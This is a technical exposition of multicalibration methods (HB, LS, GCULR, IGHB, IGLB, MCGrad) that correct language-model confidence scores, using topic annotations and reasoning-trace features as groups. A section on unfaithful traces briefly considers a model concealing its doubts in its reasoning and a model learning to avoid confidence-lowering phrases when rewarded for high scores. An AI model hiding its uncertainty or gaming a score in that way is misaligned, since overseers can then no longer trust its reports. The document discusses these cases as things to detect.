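A language model can sort questions by properties that people have chosen and described in words, whereas clustering produces unnamed groups and doesn't let people request one for a particular topic. Detommaso and colleagues did this sorting with prompts and called the technique self-annotation. Fedorova and colleagues later used a language model to sort reasoning traces, which contain information about the answer that the question lacks.

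### Annotating the questions

Detommaso and colleagues proposed asking a language model yes-or-no questions about each prompt. Their examples are whether the prompt requires at least high-school knowledge, is about mathematics or is ambiguous. Each question defines one group.

In their experiments, the researchers instead gave questions from their datasets to StableBeluga2, an open model, and instructed it to write a classification system with overlapping categories. It produced 23 categories in seven areas. Some are concrete, such as algebra, geometry and historical facts, but others, such as problem solving, analytical reasoning and inferential reasoning, are so close in meaning that a model may not tell them apart consistently. The researchers then gave the model the full list, asked which categories a question fell into, and kept those to which it gave the highest confidence.

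When the model chooses one category from a list, its probability is divided among the categories. A question about the date of a scientific discovery might get a probability of 0.50 for historical facts and 0.45 for scientific facts, whereas two separate yes-or-no questions could both get a confident yes. However, the list needs only one short reply per prompt instead of 23.

For MMLU, the researchers had the model merge the existing subjects into fewer topics, such as law, medicine and security, and then refined the mapping by hand. This gave each question a reference topic, so they could check the scores they had corrected using the model's own annotations.

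Annotated groups are easier to explain than clusters, and they are easy to add. A provider worried about drug doses can write a question about them, annotate the calibration set and refit the corrections. But annotating every new answer adds computation and delay, and the quality of the annotations depends on the model that makes them.

### What annotation errors do to the guarantee

A score that is multicalibrated over the questions a model labels as medical may still be miscalibrated on the questions that really are medical. *Multiaccuracy and Multicalibration via Proxy Groups* (Bharti, Clemens-Sewall et al., 2025) works out how large this error can be. The paper is about fairness for people whose race or sex is not on record, but its result applies to any group whose membership a program has to guess.

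Let g be the true group, ĝ the annotated group and e the share of all questions on which the two disagree. For multiaccuracy, the bound is

|E[g(X)(f(X) − Y)]| ≤ |E[ĝ(X)(f(X) − Y)]| + min(e, √(e · Brier(f))).

The corresponding bound for calibration error adds the same last term. Both sides are averages over all questions, so dividing the left side by the group's share of the questions gives the average gap within the group.

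Suppose 4% of questions are medical, the annotator misplaces 1% of all questions, and the Brier score is 0.13. Even if the score is perfect on the annotated group, the bound allows an error of 0.01, which is 0.01 / 0.04 = 25 points within the true group. To guarantee a gap of at most 5 points, the annotator could misplace no more than one question in 500. The bound describes the worst case, in which the annotator misplaces exactly the questions where the score is most wrong, so the actual gap is likely to be much smaller. Using the bound also requires a sample of questions with reliable topic labels to estimate e.

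The errors seem to have been tolerable on MMLU. When Detommaso and colleagues corrected True/False scores with IGLB over annotated topics, the calibration error fell on 15 of the 16 reference topics, although plain calibration alone achieved most of that reduction.

### Annotating the reasoning traces

Fedorova and colleagues wrote ten yes-or-no questions about the visible properties of a trace. They gave each trace and the questions to Gemma4-31B, an open model from a different family than Qwen3-8B, which wrote the traces. Gemma4-31B did not receive the original question, the extracted answer, the answer key, the correctness label or the initial score.

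| Property of the trace | What counts as a yes | Share of traces |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit uncertainty | Doubt about the final answer or a fact needed for it | 52.9% |
| Reasoned elimination | At least one candidate answer ruled out for a stated reason | 51.2% |
| Uncertainty with a decisive answer | An unqualified answer despite unresolved doubts or candidates | 46.9% |
| Multiple plausible answers | Reasons given for at least two different answers or readings | 44.9% |
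| Knowledge gap or guess | A needed fact that is unknown, half remembered, assumed or guessed | 35.6% |
| Self-correction | An earlier claim, calculation or tentative answer withdrawn or changed | 27.0% |
| Independent check | A key step tested by, for example, a second method or a counterexample | 16.5% |
| Problem with the question | A complaint that the question or its options are unclear or faulty | 8.1% |
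| Explicit certainty | High confidence stated in the answer or a key premise | 2.9% |
| Unresolved internal conflict | A contradiction that the trace identifies but leaves open | 2.8% |

The shares come from 14,609 held-out traces on MMLU, MMLU-Pro, TriviaQA and PopQA. Several definitions exclude superficial matches. The word "wait" counts as a self-correction only if a revision follows, and going through the answer options routinely does not make them plausible candidates. The groups overlap heavily. For example, most traces that express uncertainty probably also end with a decisive answer, so using both groups may add little over using one.

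In the computer-security case described earlier, the group for multiple plausible answers separated answers that were 50.0% accurate from answers that were 90.6% accurate, although their scores were almost the same. In one trace, Qwen3-8B generated arguments for two competing answers before it gave the wrong one, and the score was still 79.0%. Replacing the score of each of the roughly 87 answers in this case with the accuracy of its set would cut their Brier score from about 0.188 to 0.150. That estimate is optimistic because the new scores come from the same answers used to test them.

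Similar errors appear on other topics. Fedorova and colleagues plotted answers with initial scores of at least 0.90 on six MMLU topics, including nutrition, human geography and applied ethics. In all six, plain calibration left the score too high for traces that expressed uncertainty and too low for those that did not. A single correction for expressed uncertainty could therefore help on many topics.

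### Groups that need the guarantee and groups that expose errors

Fedorova and colleagues distinguish two reasons for putting a group on the list. A group is externally important if the use of the system requires calibrated scores for it, as it might for medicine, even if adding the group doesn't improve overall accuracy. A group is internally important if adding it exposes errors that grouping by topic misses. Traces that contain a self-correction may be such a group, although nobody needs a guarantee for them.

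This distinction changes the effect of annotation errors. If a provider promises calibrated scores on medical questions, every misclassified question weakens that promise. A trace group can instead be defined as the traces that the annotator labels "yes", so a mislabelled trace still belongs to the group, provided that the same annotator labels new traces in the same way. Careless annotation only makes the group less useful for finding errors.

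The theory concerns algorithms that correct one cell at a time, where a cell is the set of answers in one group at one score level. At each step, the basic algorithm, IGHB, finds the cell whose correction would lower the Brier score most and replaces the score there with the observed accuracy. The reduction equals the cell's share of all answers times the squared gap between score and accuracy. The algorithm stops when no group's possible reductions, summed over its score levels, exceed a tolerance α.

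Their three-case example uses α = 0.2 and starts with two groups, one containing cases 1 and 3 and the other containing case 2. The three cases are equally common.

| | True probability | Initial score | After correction | After correction with a group for case 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1 |
| Case 2 | 0 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Case 3 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Brier score | | 0.497 | 0.227 | 0.013 |

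The total for case 2 is 1/3 × 0.9² = 0.27, which is above the tolerance, so the algorithm corrects the score to 0. Cases 1 and 3 together have an average true probability of 0.5 and a score of 0.2. Their total is 2/3 × 0.3² = 0.06, which is below the tolerance, so the algorithm doesn't change their score. A separate group for case 1 has a total of 1/3 × 0.8² = 0.213, just above the tolerance, so the algorithm raises that score to 1.

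A stricter tolerance could not have replaced the new group. With a stricter tolerance and only the original groups, the algorithm would have raised both cases to 0.5 and reached a Brier score of 0.167. It could not have improved on that, because the two cases have the same confidence score and belong to the same group. In the computer-security example, the trace group separates answers that likewise share a confidence score and an original group.

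Formally, new groups are internally important if at least one of two conditions holds. Either one of their cells would, at some step, give a larger reduction than the correction chosen from the old groups, or the finished score is still not multicalibrated over the new groups. If neither holds, the algorithm makes exactly the same corrections as before and stops at the same point, so the Brier score cannot improve. (The proof assumes that the algorithm settles any ties in favour of the old groups.)

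Adding an internally important group can still make the result worse, as in the earlier counterexample. The only original group contains cases 1 and 2, and the new group contains all three cases. The tolerance is again 0.2.

| | True probability | Initial score | With the original group | With the added group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1 | 1 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Case 2 | 0 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Case 3 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
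| Brier score | | 0.560 | 0.133 | 0.320 |

With the original group, the algorithm corrects cases 1 and 2 in turn, and correcting either one first lowers the Brier score by 1/3 × 0.8² = 0.213. With the added group, it starts by correcting cases 1 and 3 together, because that lowers the Brier score more. Both cases have a score of 0.2 and their average true probability is 0.8, so the reduction is 2/3 × 0.6² = 0.24. All three scores are then 0.8. The remaining totals are 0.06 for the original group and 0.071 for the added one, both within the tolerance, so the algorithm stops.

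Cases 1 and 2 belong to the same groups, so only their different starting scores distinguished them. Once both have a score of 0.8, no later correction can separate them, and the Brier score could not fall below 0.247 even with a tolerance of zero.

Fedorova and colleagues tested whether trace groups help. On each of the four question sets, they found a step at which the algorithm chose a correction from the trace groups over the best one from the topics. They applied the two corrections separately to the same scores, and the trace correction lowered the Brier score more on held-out answers. When the algorithm ran to completion, using topics and traces together also gave Brier scores 4.5% to 15.0% lower than using topics alone.

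Alternatively, the model that produces the initial score could read the trace. Fedorova and colleagues preferred to use the trace for groups because the topics stay on the list of groups throughout, whereas a new initial score would have to be calibrated on them again. Groups can also be added to any existing score without changing how it is computed. But a provider could compute a True/False score from the trace and then multicalibrate it over topics. Fedorova and colleagues did not test this combination, so it is unclear how much the trace groups would improve an initial score that already uses the trace.

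### Smaller annotators and simple text features

Fedorova and colleagues repeated the annotation with Qwen3-8B, which was classifying its own traces, and with the smaller Qwen3-4B. They also tried four features that need no language model: the length of the trace and the frequencies of hedging words such as "perhaps", contrasts such as "however" and tentative phrases such as "I think". For each feature, they used a separate labelled sample to choose the threshold that best separated correct from incorrect answers, measured by squared error. Each threshold split the traces into two groups, making eight in all. The table gives the Brier scores on held-out answers.

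| Groups | MMLU | MMLU-Pro | TriviaQA | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topics only | 0.127 | 0.163 | 0.185 | 0.114 |
| Topics and Qwen3-4B annotations | 0.124 | 0.155 | 0.178 | 0.109 |
| Topics and Qwen3-8B annotations | 0.121 | 0.149 | 0.170 | 0.108 |
| Topics and Gemma4-31B annotations | 0.112 | 0.139 | 0.163 | 0.109 |
| Topics and text features | 0.118 | 0.148 | 0.171 | 0.113 |

Every set of trace groups did better than topics alone on every question set. The standard errors are 0.003 or 0.004, so the smallest gains are weak evidence individually. However, all the methods used the same answers, so the differences between them are more reliable than these errors suggest. Annotations by Qwen3-4B were not good enough to replace the topics. Without the topics, the annotations gave the same Brier scores as the topics did on MMLU and MMLU-Pro, and a worse score, 0.129, on PopQA.

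On the first three question sets, the text features did about as well as Qwen3-8B and achieved roughly 60% of the gain from Gemma4-31B, without any model calls. On PopQA, they added almost nothing. Unlike the ten diagnostic questions, the text features required correctness labels to set their thresholds.

Gemma4-31B may have done best because it labels the properties more accurately. It may also be able to answer some of the questions itself, since a trace usually repeats much of the question. If it can tell that an argument is wrong, it might be more likely to label it as containing unresolved doubt. A larger model would be better at both labelling and answering, so the comparison cannot separate the two explanations. But word counts and trace length don't depend on knowing the answers, so that ability probably doesn't account for the whole gain.

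Other research supports using trace length, within limits. *U-Space* (2026) pooled traces from three models on four benchmarks and found that the median incorrect trace was between 1.33 and 4.79 times as long as the median correct one. The distributions overlapped substantially, which is less of a problem when length defines a group than when it is used to score each answer individually. In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026), length had AUROCs between 0.838 and 0.929 for eight models on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems. However, it carried over to other benchmarks worse than the other signals did, so a length threshold chosen on one kind of question may work badly on another.

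The evidence that wrong attempts contain more hedging is mixed. *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (2026) compared correct and wrong attempts while controlling for length. On the H-ARC tasks, wrong attempts had 0.435 more hedging expressions per 1,000 characters, with a standard error of 0.128. On another set of tasks, the difference was 0.817 with a standard error of 0.834, which is compatible with no effect.

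Models also differ in how they express doubt, so a fixed word list can miss much of it. *SELFDOUBT* (2026) describes how to build a list for each model. Several language models generate candidate words for doubt and for checking, an embedding-based filter removes the outliers, and unlabelled traces from the target model supply further expressions. Fedorova and colleagues did not use such lists, but a provider could easily define groups with them.

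### Unfaithful and hidden traces

*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) defines a trace as faithful if its steps correspond to the process that produced the answer. Researchers often test this by putting a cue in the prompt and checking whether the model acknowledges the cue's influence. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (Chua and Evans, 2025) reports such a test on MMLU questions. Three reasoning models described the cues much more reliably than all the other models tested, but these three were still far from reliable in other tests. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites a finding that when reasoning models rely on hints, they mention them less than 20% of the time. *Lie to Me* (2026) reviews evidence that faithfulness varies with the model, the task and the structure of the reasoning.

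Trace groups need a statistical link between the text and the errors in the score, and that link must be the same for new answers as in the calibration set. The trace doesn't have to be faithful. The correction for computer security would work even if Qwen3-8B had settled on its answer before writing about the alternatives, as long as such traces went with wrong answers as often as in the calibration set. *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (2026) gives some reason to expect a link. It reports that uncertainty measured along the trace strongly predicted correctness in mathematics and logic, even though training by reinforcement learning rewards only correct answers, not valid traces.

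Fedorova and colleagues argue that even attempts at concealment can be useful. If a model tried to hide its doubts by writing with unusual confidence, a diagnostic question about that style could identify the affected traces. This works only if the concealment leaves some sign in the trace. If a model copies a misleading hint from the prompt and writes the same derivation it would have written without the hint, no question about the trace could distinguish the two cases, although a question about the prompt might.

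Training can also weaken the link. A model rewarded for high confidence scores could learn to avoid the phrases that lower them. Fedorova and colleagues never use the corrected scores as a training signal, so their procedure creates no such incentive. Other training could still change how the model writes, and the old corrections might then no longer fit.

The trace must also be available for every new answer, because group membership has to be checked when the score is used. A company that runs its own model can read the traces and pass on only the score. Outside developers have only what the API returns, and a provider may withhold the trace, just as it may withhold token probabilities. If the provider returns a summary instead, developers could form groups from the summaries, provided that those in the calibration set were made in the same way. If it returns neither, they can only use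 groups based on the question and the answer.

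## How the scores are corrected

Once every answer in the calibration set has an initial score, a correctness label and a record of the groups it belongs to, an algorithm can fit a rule that turns initial scores into corrected ones. Detommaso and colleagues compared five such algorithms, from plain calibration to full multicalibration. None of the algorithms changes the language model or its answers.

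A small example shows how the algorithms differ. Suppose that 400 answers all have an initial score of 0.8. Half of the prompts are medical and half are ambiguous, which gives four kinds of prompt with 100 answers each:

| | Ambiguous | Not ambiguous |
|---|---|---|
| Medical | 40% correct | 80% correct |
| Not medical | 60% correct | 90% correct |

The three groups are medical prompts, ambiguous prompts and all prompts. Prompts that are both medical and ambiguous do not form a separate group. The Brier score starts at 0.2350, and no confidence score that depends only on whether a prompt is medical and whether it is ambiguous can bring it below 0.1825.

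### Corrections that ignore the groups

Histogram binning (HB) rounds each initial score to the nearest point on an evenly spaced grid, 0, 1/m, 2/m and so on up to 1. It then adds the average error at each grid point p:

f̂(x) = p + E[Y − p | f′(X) = p],

where f′ is the rounded score. This replaces p with the accuracy of the answers there. In the example, 270 of the 400 answers are correct, so 0.8 becomes 0.675. The Brier score falls by the squared gap, 0.125² = 0.0156, to 0.2194.

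On the fitting data, HB always brings the calibration error to zero. Rounding can cancel part of the gain in Brier score. A finer grid reduces this loss but leaves fewer answers at each point. HB also corrects each grid point separately, so it can reverse the order of the scores. If answers scored 0.7 happen to be right more often than answers scored 0.8, the answers scored 0.7 end up with the higher score.

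Linear scaling (LS) uses only two numbers, a and b:

f̂(x) = expit(a + b · logit f(x)).

The logit of p is its log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), and expit turns log-odds back into a probability. LS fits a and b by minimising the Brier score. With a = 0 and b = 0.5, for example, a score of 0.9 (odds of 9 to 1) becomes 0.75 (odds of 3 to 1), while a score of 0.5 stays the same. Platt scaling and temperature scaling are closely related to LS.

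LS needs little data and keeps the order of the scores if b is positive, but it can only remove errors that follow a straight line in log-odds, so some calibration error may remain even on the fitting data. In the example, LS gives the same result as HB because all the answers have the same initial score. Both methods assign 0.675 to the medical and ambiguous answers, of which only 40% are correct.

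### One adjustment per group

Group-conditional unbiased logistic regression (GCULR) adds a constant λ_g to the log-odds for every group g that an answer belongs to:

logit f̂(x) = logit f(x) + Σ_g λ_g g(x).

An answer in two groups receives both adjustments, so the regression has to fit them all together. It chooses the values that minimise the log loss,

L = −E[Y ln f̂(X) + (1 − Y) ln(1 − f̂(X))].

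This choice removes the average error in each group. If the log-odds of one answer rise slightly, its log loss changes at the rate

−Y(1 − f̂) + (1 − Y)f̂ = f̂ − Y.

Changing λ_g moves the log-odds of the group's members and nobody else's, so

∂L/∂λ_g = E[g(X)(f̂(X) − Y)] = P(g(X) = 1) · E[f̂(X) − Y | g(X) = 1].

At the minimum this derivative is zero for every group, so the score is multiaccurate. The log loss is convex in the adjustments, so any local minimum is also a global minimum. But if all of a group's answers in the fitting data are correct, the loss has no minimum, and λ_g grows without limit unless the user adds a penalty or a cap.

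Detommaso and colleagues state the same result, but their proof for the log loss has a gap. They add the adjustments to the score itself and rely on an inequality that can fail when some errors are positive and others are negative. The result is exact when the adjustments are added to the score's log-odds instead.

An older version adds the adjustments directly to the score and fits them by least squares. In the example, it adds 0.125 for every answer, subtracts 0.15 for medical prompts and subtracts 0.35 for ambiguous ones. The scores become 0.425 for prompts that are both medical and ambiguous, 0.775 for medical only, 0.575 for ambiguous only and 0.925 for neither. Each score is off by 2.5 percentage points, but the errors cancel within every group, and the Brier score is 0.1831.

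The logistic version, GCULR, gives all four accuracies exactly, but only because the numbers in the example happen to fit a pattern in which each property multiplies the odds of a correct answer by a fixed factor. The odds are 9 to 1 for prompts with neither property. A medical prompt multiplies these odds by 4/9 and an ambiguous one by 1/6, so a prompt with both should have odds of 9 × 4/9 × 1/6 = 2/3, or an accuracy of 40%. If prompts with both properties were harder than the two factors imply, GCULR's estimates would be wrong too.

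GCULR also does not correct errors that cancel out within a group. It would leave the earlier citation scores of 0.90 and 0.40 unchanged, because their average already equals the accuracy of 0.65. LS fitted to these citations would set the slope b to zero and give them all 0.65. A regression that also fits a coefficient for the initial log-odds could combine the two corrections.

### One cell at a time

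Iterative grouped histogram binning (IGHB) looks for errors at each score level within each group. The user chooses a tolerance α, which also sets the grid:

1. Round every score to a grid with m steps, where m is 1/α rounded up.
2. For each cell, meaning one group at one grid score v, find the accuracy u and multiply the squared gap (v − u)² by the cell's share of all answers.
3. Add up these values within each group, and stop if no group's total exceeds α.
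4. Otherwise, take the cell with the largest value and shift its score from v to u.
5. Round the new score to the grid and return to step 2.

The stopping rule is the definition of α-approximate multicalibration with both sides multiplied by the group's share of the answers.

The value in step 2 is how much the shift, before rounding, lowers the Brier score on the fitting data. This is because the shift removes the cell's squared calibration gap and doesn't change the scores of answers outside the cell.

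In the first round of the example, the three cells have values of 0.0156 for all prompts, 0.5 × 0.2² = 0.0200 for medical prompts and 0.5 × 0.3² = 0.0450 for ambiguous prompts. IGHB picks the largest and lowers the score of all ambiguous answers from 0.8 to 0.5. The largest remaining total is 0.0025, for the medical group. This is below α = 0.01, so the algorithm stops, with a Brier score of 0.1900. Answers to prompts that are both medical and ambiguous still have a score that is 10 points too high.

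With α below 0.0006, it continues to the four true values:

| Cell | Kinds of prompt affected | Shift | Brier score afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous at 0.8 | Both properties, ambiguous only | 0.8 to 0.5 | 0.1900 |
| Medical at 0.5 | Both properties | 0.5 to 0.4 | 0.1875 |
| Ambiguous at 0.5 | Ambiguous only | 0.5 to 0.6 | 0.1850 |
| All at 0.8 | Medical only, neither | 0.8 to 0.85 | 0.1838 |
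| Medical at 0.85 | Medical only | 0.85 to 0.8 | 0.1831 |
| All at 0.85 | Neither | 0.85 to 0.9 | 0.1825 |

IGHB can correct the scores for prompts that are both medical and ambiguous, even though that combination is not a group. After the first shift, the answers to these prompts are the only medical ones with a score of 0.5, so they form their own cell. A later shift can also undo an earlier one. The fourth shift makes the score for medical-only prompts worse, and the fifth restores it.

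With α = 0.01, IGHB does worse than the least-squares fit, even though that fit aims only at multiaccuracy, a weaker guarantee. A method with a stronger guarantee can leave larger errors when its tolerance is loose and the data happen to suit the other method.

The fitted correction is an ordered list of shifts, each for one group and one score. To score a new answer, a provider rounds the answer's initial score and goes through the list in order, applying each shift whose group includes the answer and whose score matches the answer's current score. For example, a medical and ambiguous answer with an initial score of 0.8 is shifted first to 0.5 and then to 0.4. Applying the list takes very little computation compared with generating the answer.

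### Why the corrections come to an end

Groups overlap, so a shift that improves the scores for one group can worsen them for another. The algorithm still cannot cycle forever, because each round lowers the Brier score, which cannot go below zero.

If a group's total exceeds α, that total comes from at most m + 1 grid scores. At least one of the group's cells must therefore have a value above α/(m + 1), which is close to α² when α is small. Rounding the new score moves it by at most half a grid step and costs at most α²/4. For any α up to 1/2, each round therefore lowers the Brier score by at least α²/4. Since the score starts at no more than 1, IGHB stops after fewer than

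4/α²

rounds. This is a worst case. For α = 0.01 the limit is 40,000 rounds, whereas the example needed one.

The argument proves that IGHB reaches its tolerance on the fitting data, but not that it reaches the lowest possible Brier score. As the earlier three-case example showed, taking the largest available reduction can merge scores that the algorithm should have kept apart. The first rounding can also raise the Brier score slightly, and Detommaso and colleagues allow for this with an extra term of α in their bound. At α = 0.01, that term is as large as some of the improvements reported for multicalibration.

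Rounding scores to a coarse grid merges answers whose scores should differ, while a fine grid leaves few answers in each cell. *Augmented Feature Boosting for Multicalibration* (2026) traces this problem to repeated rounding. Each boosting step treats the rounded scores as separate buckets, so the amount of data the algorithm needs depends on the grid the user chooses.

### Why IGHB overfits

IGHB measures each cell's accuracy on the fitting data, which differs by chance from the true accuracy. Suppose a cell holds 1% of the answers and its score and true accuracy are both 0.8, but only 60% of its answers in the fitting data happen to be correct. Shifting the score to 0.6 lowers the Brier score on the fitting data by 0.01 × 0.2² = 0.0004, but raises it by the same amount on new answers.

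The selection rule makes this worse because IGHB searches many cells for the largest apparent error, and so tends to pick cells where chance has exaggerated it. A small cell can show a large gap by chance alone, and the number of shifts grows as the algorithm runs. The problem isn't visible in the fitting data, because the Brier score there continues to fall.

### What IGLB changes

Iterative grouped linear binning (IGLB) makes four changes to reduce overfitting. The most important replaces single score levels with one-sided ranges. Within a group, IGLB considers all answers with a score of at most p, or all those with a score of at least p. If a group has 200 answers spread evenly over ten levels, a single level contains 20 of them, while a range covering half the levels contains 100. The range's measured accuracy is therefore much more reliable. If the scores are too high throughout the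 upper half, one correction can also replace several.

Exact multicalibration means the same thing with either kind of cell, provided that accuracy varies continuously with the score. If the errors in a group sum to zero over all scores up to 0.7 and over all scores up to 0.8, they must also sum to zero between 0.7 and 0.8. The same holds for any band, however narrow, so the average error must be zero at every score level. Approximate multicalibration, however, can depend on the kind of cell. If scores are alternately too high and too low at neighbouring levels, the errors largely cancel over a long range, and an algorithm that stops early may leave them uncorrected.

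A range contains many different scores, so a constant shift no longer works well. For example, adding 0.1 to every score would turn 0.95 into 1.05. IGLB instead fits LS inside the selected range, which keeps every score between 0 and 1 and can stretch or compress the scores as well as move them. Detommaso and colleagues argue that the convergence proof still holds because a constant shift is a special case of a linear correction. A constant shift is strictly a special case when the line is fitted to the score itself, but only approximately when it is fitted to the log-odds.

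IGLB sets aside part of the calibration set as a validation sample. After each proposed correction, it checks the Brier score on that sample and stops if the score has not fallen. It also stops if the selected range contains less than a minimum share of the answers. Either rule ends the whole run, even if other groups still have errors that a further correction could reduce.

Detommaso and colleagues describe IGLB as guaranteeing multicalibration, but their published algorithm never checks whether the score has reached a tolerance α. It stops when the validation score no longer improves or the selected range is too small. The final score may therefore not be multicalibrated to within α, even on the fitting data. Stopping this way is probably still reasonable in practice, because a guarantee reached by fitting noise has little value for new answers.

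### Which changes matter

Detommaso and colleagues tested two of the changes separately in an ablation, an experiment that adds or removes parts of a method to see what each contributes. They used True/False scores, clusters as groups and four language models that are now old. The table gives the average Brier scores.

| Question set | IGHB | IGHB with linear corrections | IGHB with one-sided ranges | IGLB |
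|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigBench | 0.2588 | 0.2521 | 0.2428 | 0.2416 |
| MMLU | 0.2517 | 0.2597 | 0.2269 | 0.2254 |
| OpenBookQA | 0.2517 | 0.2583 | 0.2372 | 0.2360 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.3051 | 0.3421 | 0.2043 | 0.2016 |
| MathQA | 0.1898 | 0.2000 | 0.1730 | 0.1727 |
| TriviaQA | 0.2078 | 0.2243 | 0.1977 | 0.1974 |

One-sided ranges alone achieved between 92% and 98% of IGLB's improvement over IGHB. The experiment does not show how much of the remaining 2% to 8% came from linear corrections, early stopping or the minimum size, because only the full IGLB included all of them.

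Linear corrections without one-sided ranges made the result worse on five of the six question sets. Detommaso and colleagues explain that the score is almost constant within an ordinary cell, so a line only adds a way to overfit. This explanation is incomplete, because if every answer in a cell had exactly the same score, a line could only give them all one new value. The best such value is the one IGHB already uses, so the two versions should then agree. The harm probably comes from details of the implementation, such as scores that still varied slightly within a cell.

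IGHB performed nearly as well as IGLB when Fedorova and colleagues fitted both to answers by Qwen3-8B, using topics and reasoning traces as groups. The two algorithms had the same Brier score on MMLU, at 0.112. IGLB was slightly worse on MMLU-Pro (0.141 against 0.139) and better on TriviaQA (0.158 against 0.163) and PopQA (0.103 against 0.109). Neither algorithm had consistently lower calibration error within topics. Fedorova and colleagues used a validation procedure when they fitted IGHB, which may have prevented much of the overfitting seen in 2024. With that procedure, the choice of algorithm seems to matter much less than the choice of groups.

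### Boosting without a list of groups

All the group-based methods so far need someone to supply the groups. Tax, Haimovich and colleagues (2025) removed this requirement in *MCGRAD*. Most of them worked at Meta, where they found that many engineers struggled to define relevant groups. Their method, MCGrad, needs only a set of features, such as age and country, and searches for the regions where the scores are wrong.

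MCGrad uses gradient-boosted decision trees. A decision tree sorts cases with a series of yes-or-no tests and assigns a number to each final set, called a leaf. Boosting adds many small trees one after another, each fitted to the remaining errors. MCGrad includes the current score among the features, so a tree can test whether a user is over 60 and then whether the score is above 0.7. The resulting leaf is the same kind of cell that IGHB corrects, but MCGrad finds it without a list of groups.

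The mathematics is the same as for GCULR, with a tree h in place of the group g. If the trees in round t minimise the log loss exactly, then

E[h(X, fₜ₋₁(X)) · (Y − fₜ(X))] = 0 for every tree h.

The new score fₜ is almost multicalibrated. It has no average error in any region that the trees can define, but those regions depend on the old score fₜ₋₁. Correcting the scores moves some answers into different regions, where new errors may appear, so MCGrad repeats the procedure with the new score as a feature. If the score stops changing, fₜ equals fₜ₋₁, and fₜ is multicalibrated over all the regions that the trees can define.

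One round is often not enough. In tests on 11 public datasets, the method needed between 20 and 35 rounds on four of the largest. On six of the 11, the multicalibration error more than doubled when the method was limited to one round.

Tax and colleagues could bound the remaining error by the change between rounds, but they did not prove that this change shrinks to zero. In *On the Convergence of Multicalibration Gradient Boosting*, Haimovich, Linder and colleagues (2026) proved that the smallest change over T rounds shrinks at least as fast as 1/√T under certain conditions, including that the trees come close to the best fit in each round. The bound on the multicalibration error for the fitting data shrinks at the same rate, so running four times as many rounds halves it.

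Haimovich and colleagues prove a much slower rate for new data, and only for functions that respond smoothly to the current score. Ordinary decision trees don't meet this condition, because a tiny change in the score can move a case across a split. Their experiments show that the method needs early stopping on held-out data.

MCGrad chooses the number of rounds on a validation sample and then refits the model on all the data. If the first round makes the validation loss worse, it leaves the original scores unchanged. It also limits how small a leaf can be by setting a minimum for the sum of f(x)(1 − f(x)) over the leaf's cases, where f(x) is the score, instead of a minimum number of cases. With a minimum of 20, a leaf needs 80 cases if their scores are 0.5, but about 2,000 if their scores are 0.99. Without this limit, a leaf of high-scoring cases that all happened to be positive could push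 their scores to 1.

### Results from Meta

The 11 public datasets are tables of data about people, such as census records, loan applications and medical surveys. Tax and colleagues measured the strongest statistical evidence of miscalibration in any of a very large collection of groups. MCGrad reduced this measure by an average of 56.1%, compared with 11.9% for a related boosting method that works from a list of groups and 1.4% for the original algorithm of Hébert-Johnson and colleagues.

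Most of this advantage came from the extra features. The two other methods received only a short list of groups, while the test covered many groups that were not on it. On the listed groups alone, MCGrad's average improvement was 54% and the related boosting method's was 51%. On a census task about whether people had moved house, MCGrad's error across the larger set of groups was 5.9 with all the features, but 55.2 when it received only the listed groups as features, about the same as the related method's 54.9.

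At Meta, the researchers deployed MCGrad on hundreds of models that together make over a million predictions per second. In live experiments with 27 models on one platform, MCGrad was significantly better than Platt scaling on 24, and the MCGrad versions of those models went into use. These experiments are the stronger evidence because they compare MCGrad with a good method of plain calibration.

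On a second platform, adding MCGrad improved log loss for 88.7% of 120 models in the first period and 80.3% of 65 models in the second. Expected calibration error, a common measure of plain calibration, improved for about 86% of models in both periods. But the comparison was with uncalibrated models, so plain calibration might have produced much of the gain. The typical effect was also small, with a median reduction in log loss of 1.39% in the first period and 0.86% in the second.

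Some models got worse despite the early stopping. In the second period, the expected calibration error rose by at least 26% for the worst tenth of models. The researchers examined a sample of the worst cases and attributed most of them to engineers' mistakes in setting up the training and test data, such as drawing them from different populations. A validation sample taken from the training data cannot reveal such a mismatch.

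These results concern models that predict yes-or-no outcomes at a web company, not the correctness of language model answers. Tax and colleagues suggest that MCGrad could work on text through embeddings, but did not test this. A provider could supply the embedding coordinates, the annotations and the length of the reasoning trace as features, and use the trees to find combinations of them. Any topic that needs a guarantee would still have to be its own feature.

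## Gains over plain calibration on question answering

Multicalibration usually lowers the Brier score of a raw confidence score a great deal, but plain calibration, which needs no groups, may account for most of that improvement. The groups' contribution is the further improvement over the best plainly calibrated score for the same answers.

Raw scores often do worse than giving every answer a score of 0.5. That constant score always has a Brier score of 0.25, because it is 0.5 away from the label whether the answer is right or wrong. In the 2024 experiments by Detommaso and colleagues, the raw True/False scores had an average Brier score above 0.25 on all six question sets. In the 2026 experiments by Fedorova and colleagues, the raw score had a Brier score above 0.25 on three of four. A method can therefore improve greatly on a raw score and still be useless for deciding which answers to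 trust.

### Six question sets and four older models

Detommaso and colleagues used MMLU, TruthfulQA, TriviaQA, BigBench (a collection of varied tasks), OpenBookQA (science questions) and MathQA (mathematical word problems). They took answers and scores from StableBeluga-13B, Flan-T5-base, Bloomz-7b1 and Mistral-7B, all far weaker than current models. They fitted the corrections on a random 80% of each question set and tested them on the other 20%.

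Their main results use the True/False score, with clusters of prompt embeddings as the groups. The table gives Brier scores averaged over the four models. The gain is IGLB's percentage improvement over the better of HB and LS, and the spread is the standard deviation of IGLB's Brier score across the models.

| Question set | Raw | HB | LS | GCULR | IGLB | Gain | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
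| BigBench | 0.3242 | 0.2444 | 0.2459 | 0.2432 | 0.2416 | 1.1% | 0.0027 |
| MMLU | 0.3045 | 0.2300 | 0.2281 | 0.2239 | 0.2254 | 1.2% | 0.0084 |
| OpenBookQA | 0.2608 | 0.2357 | 0.2360 | 0.2354 | 0.2360 | −0.1% | 0.0091 |
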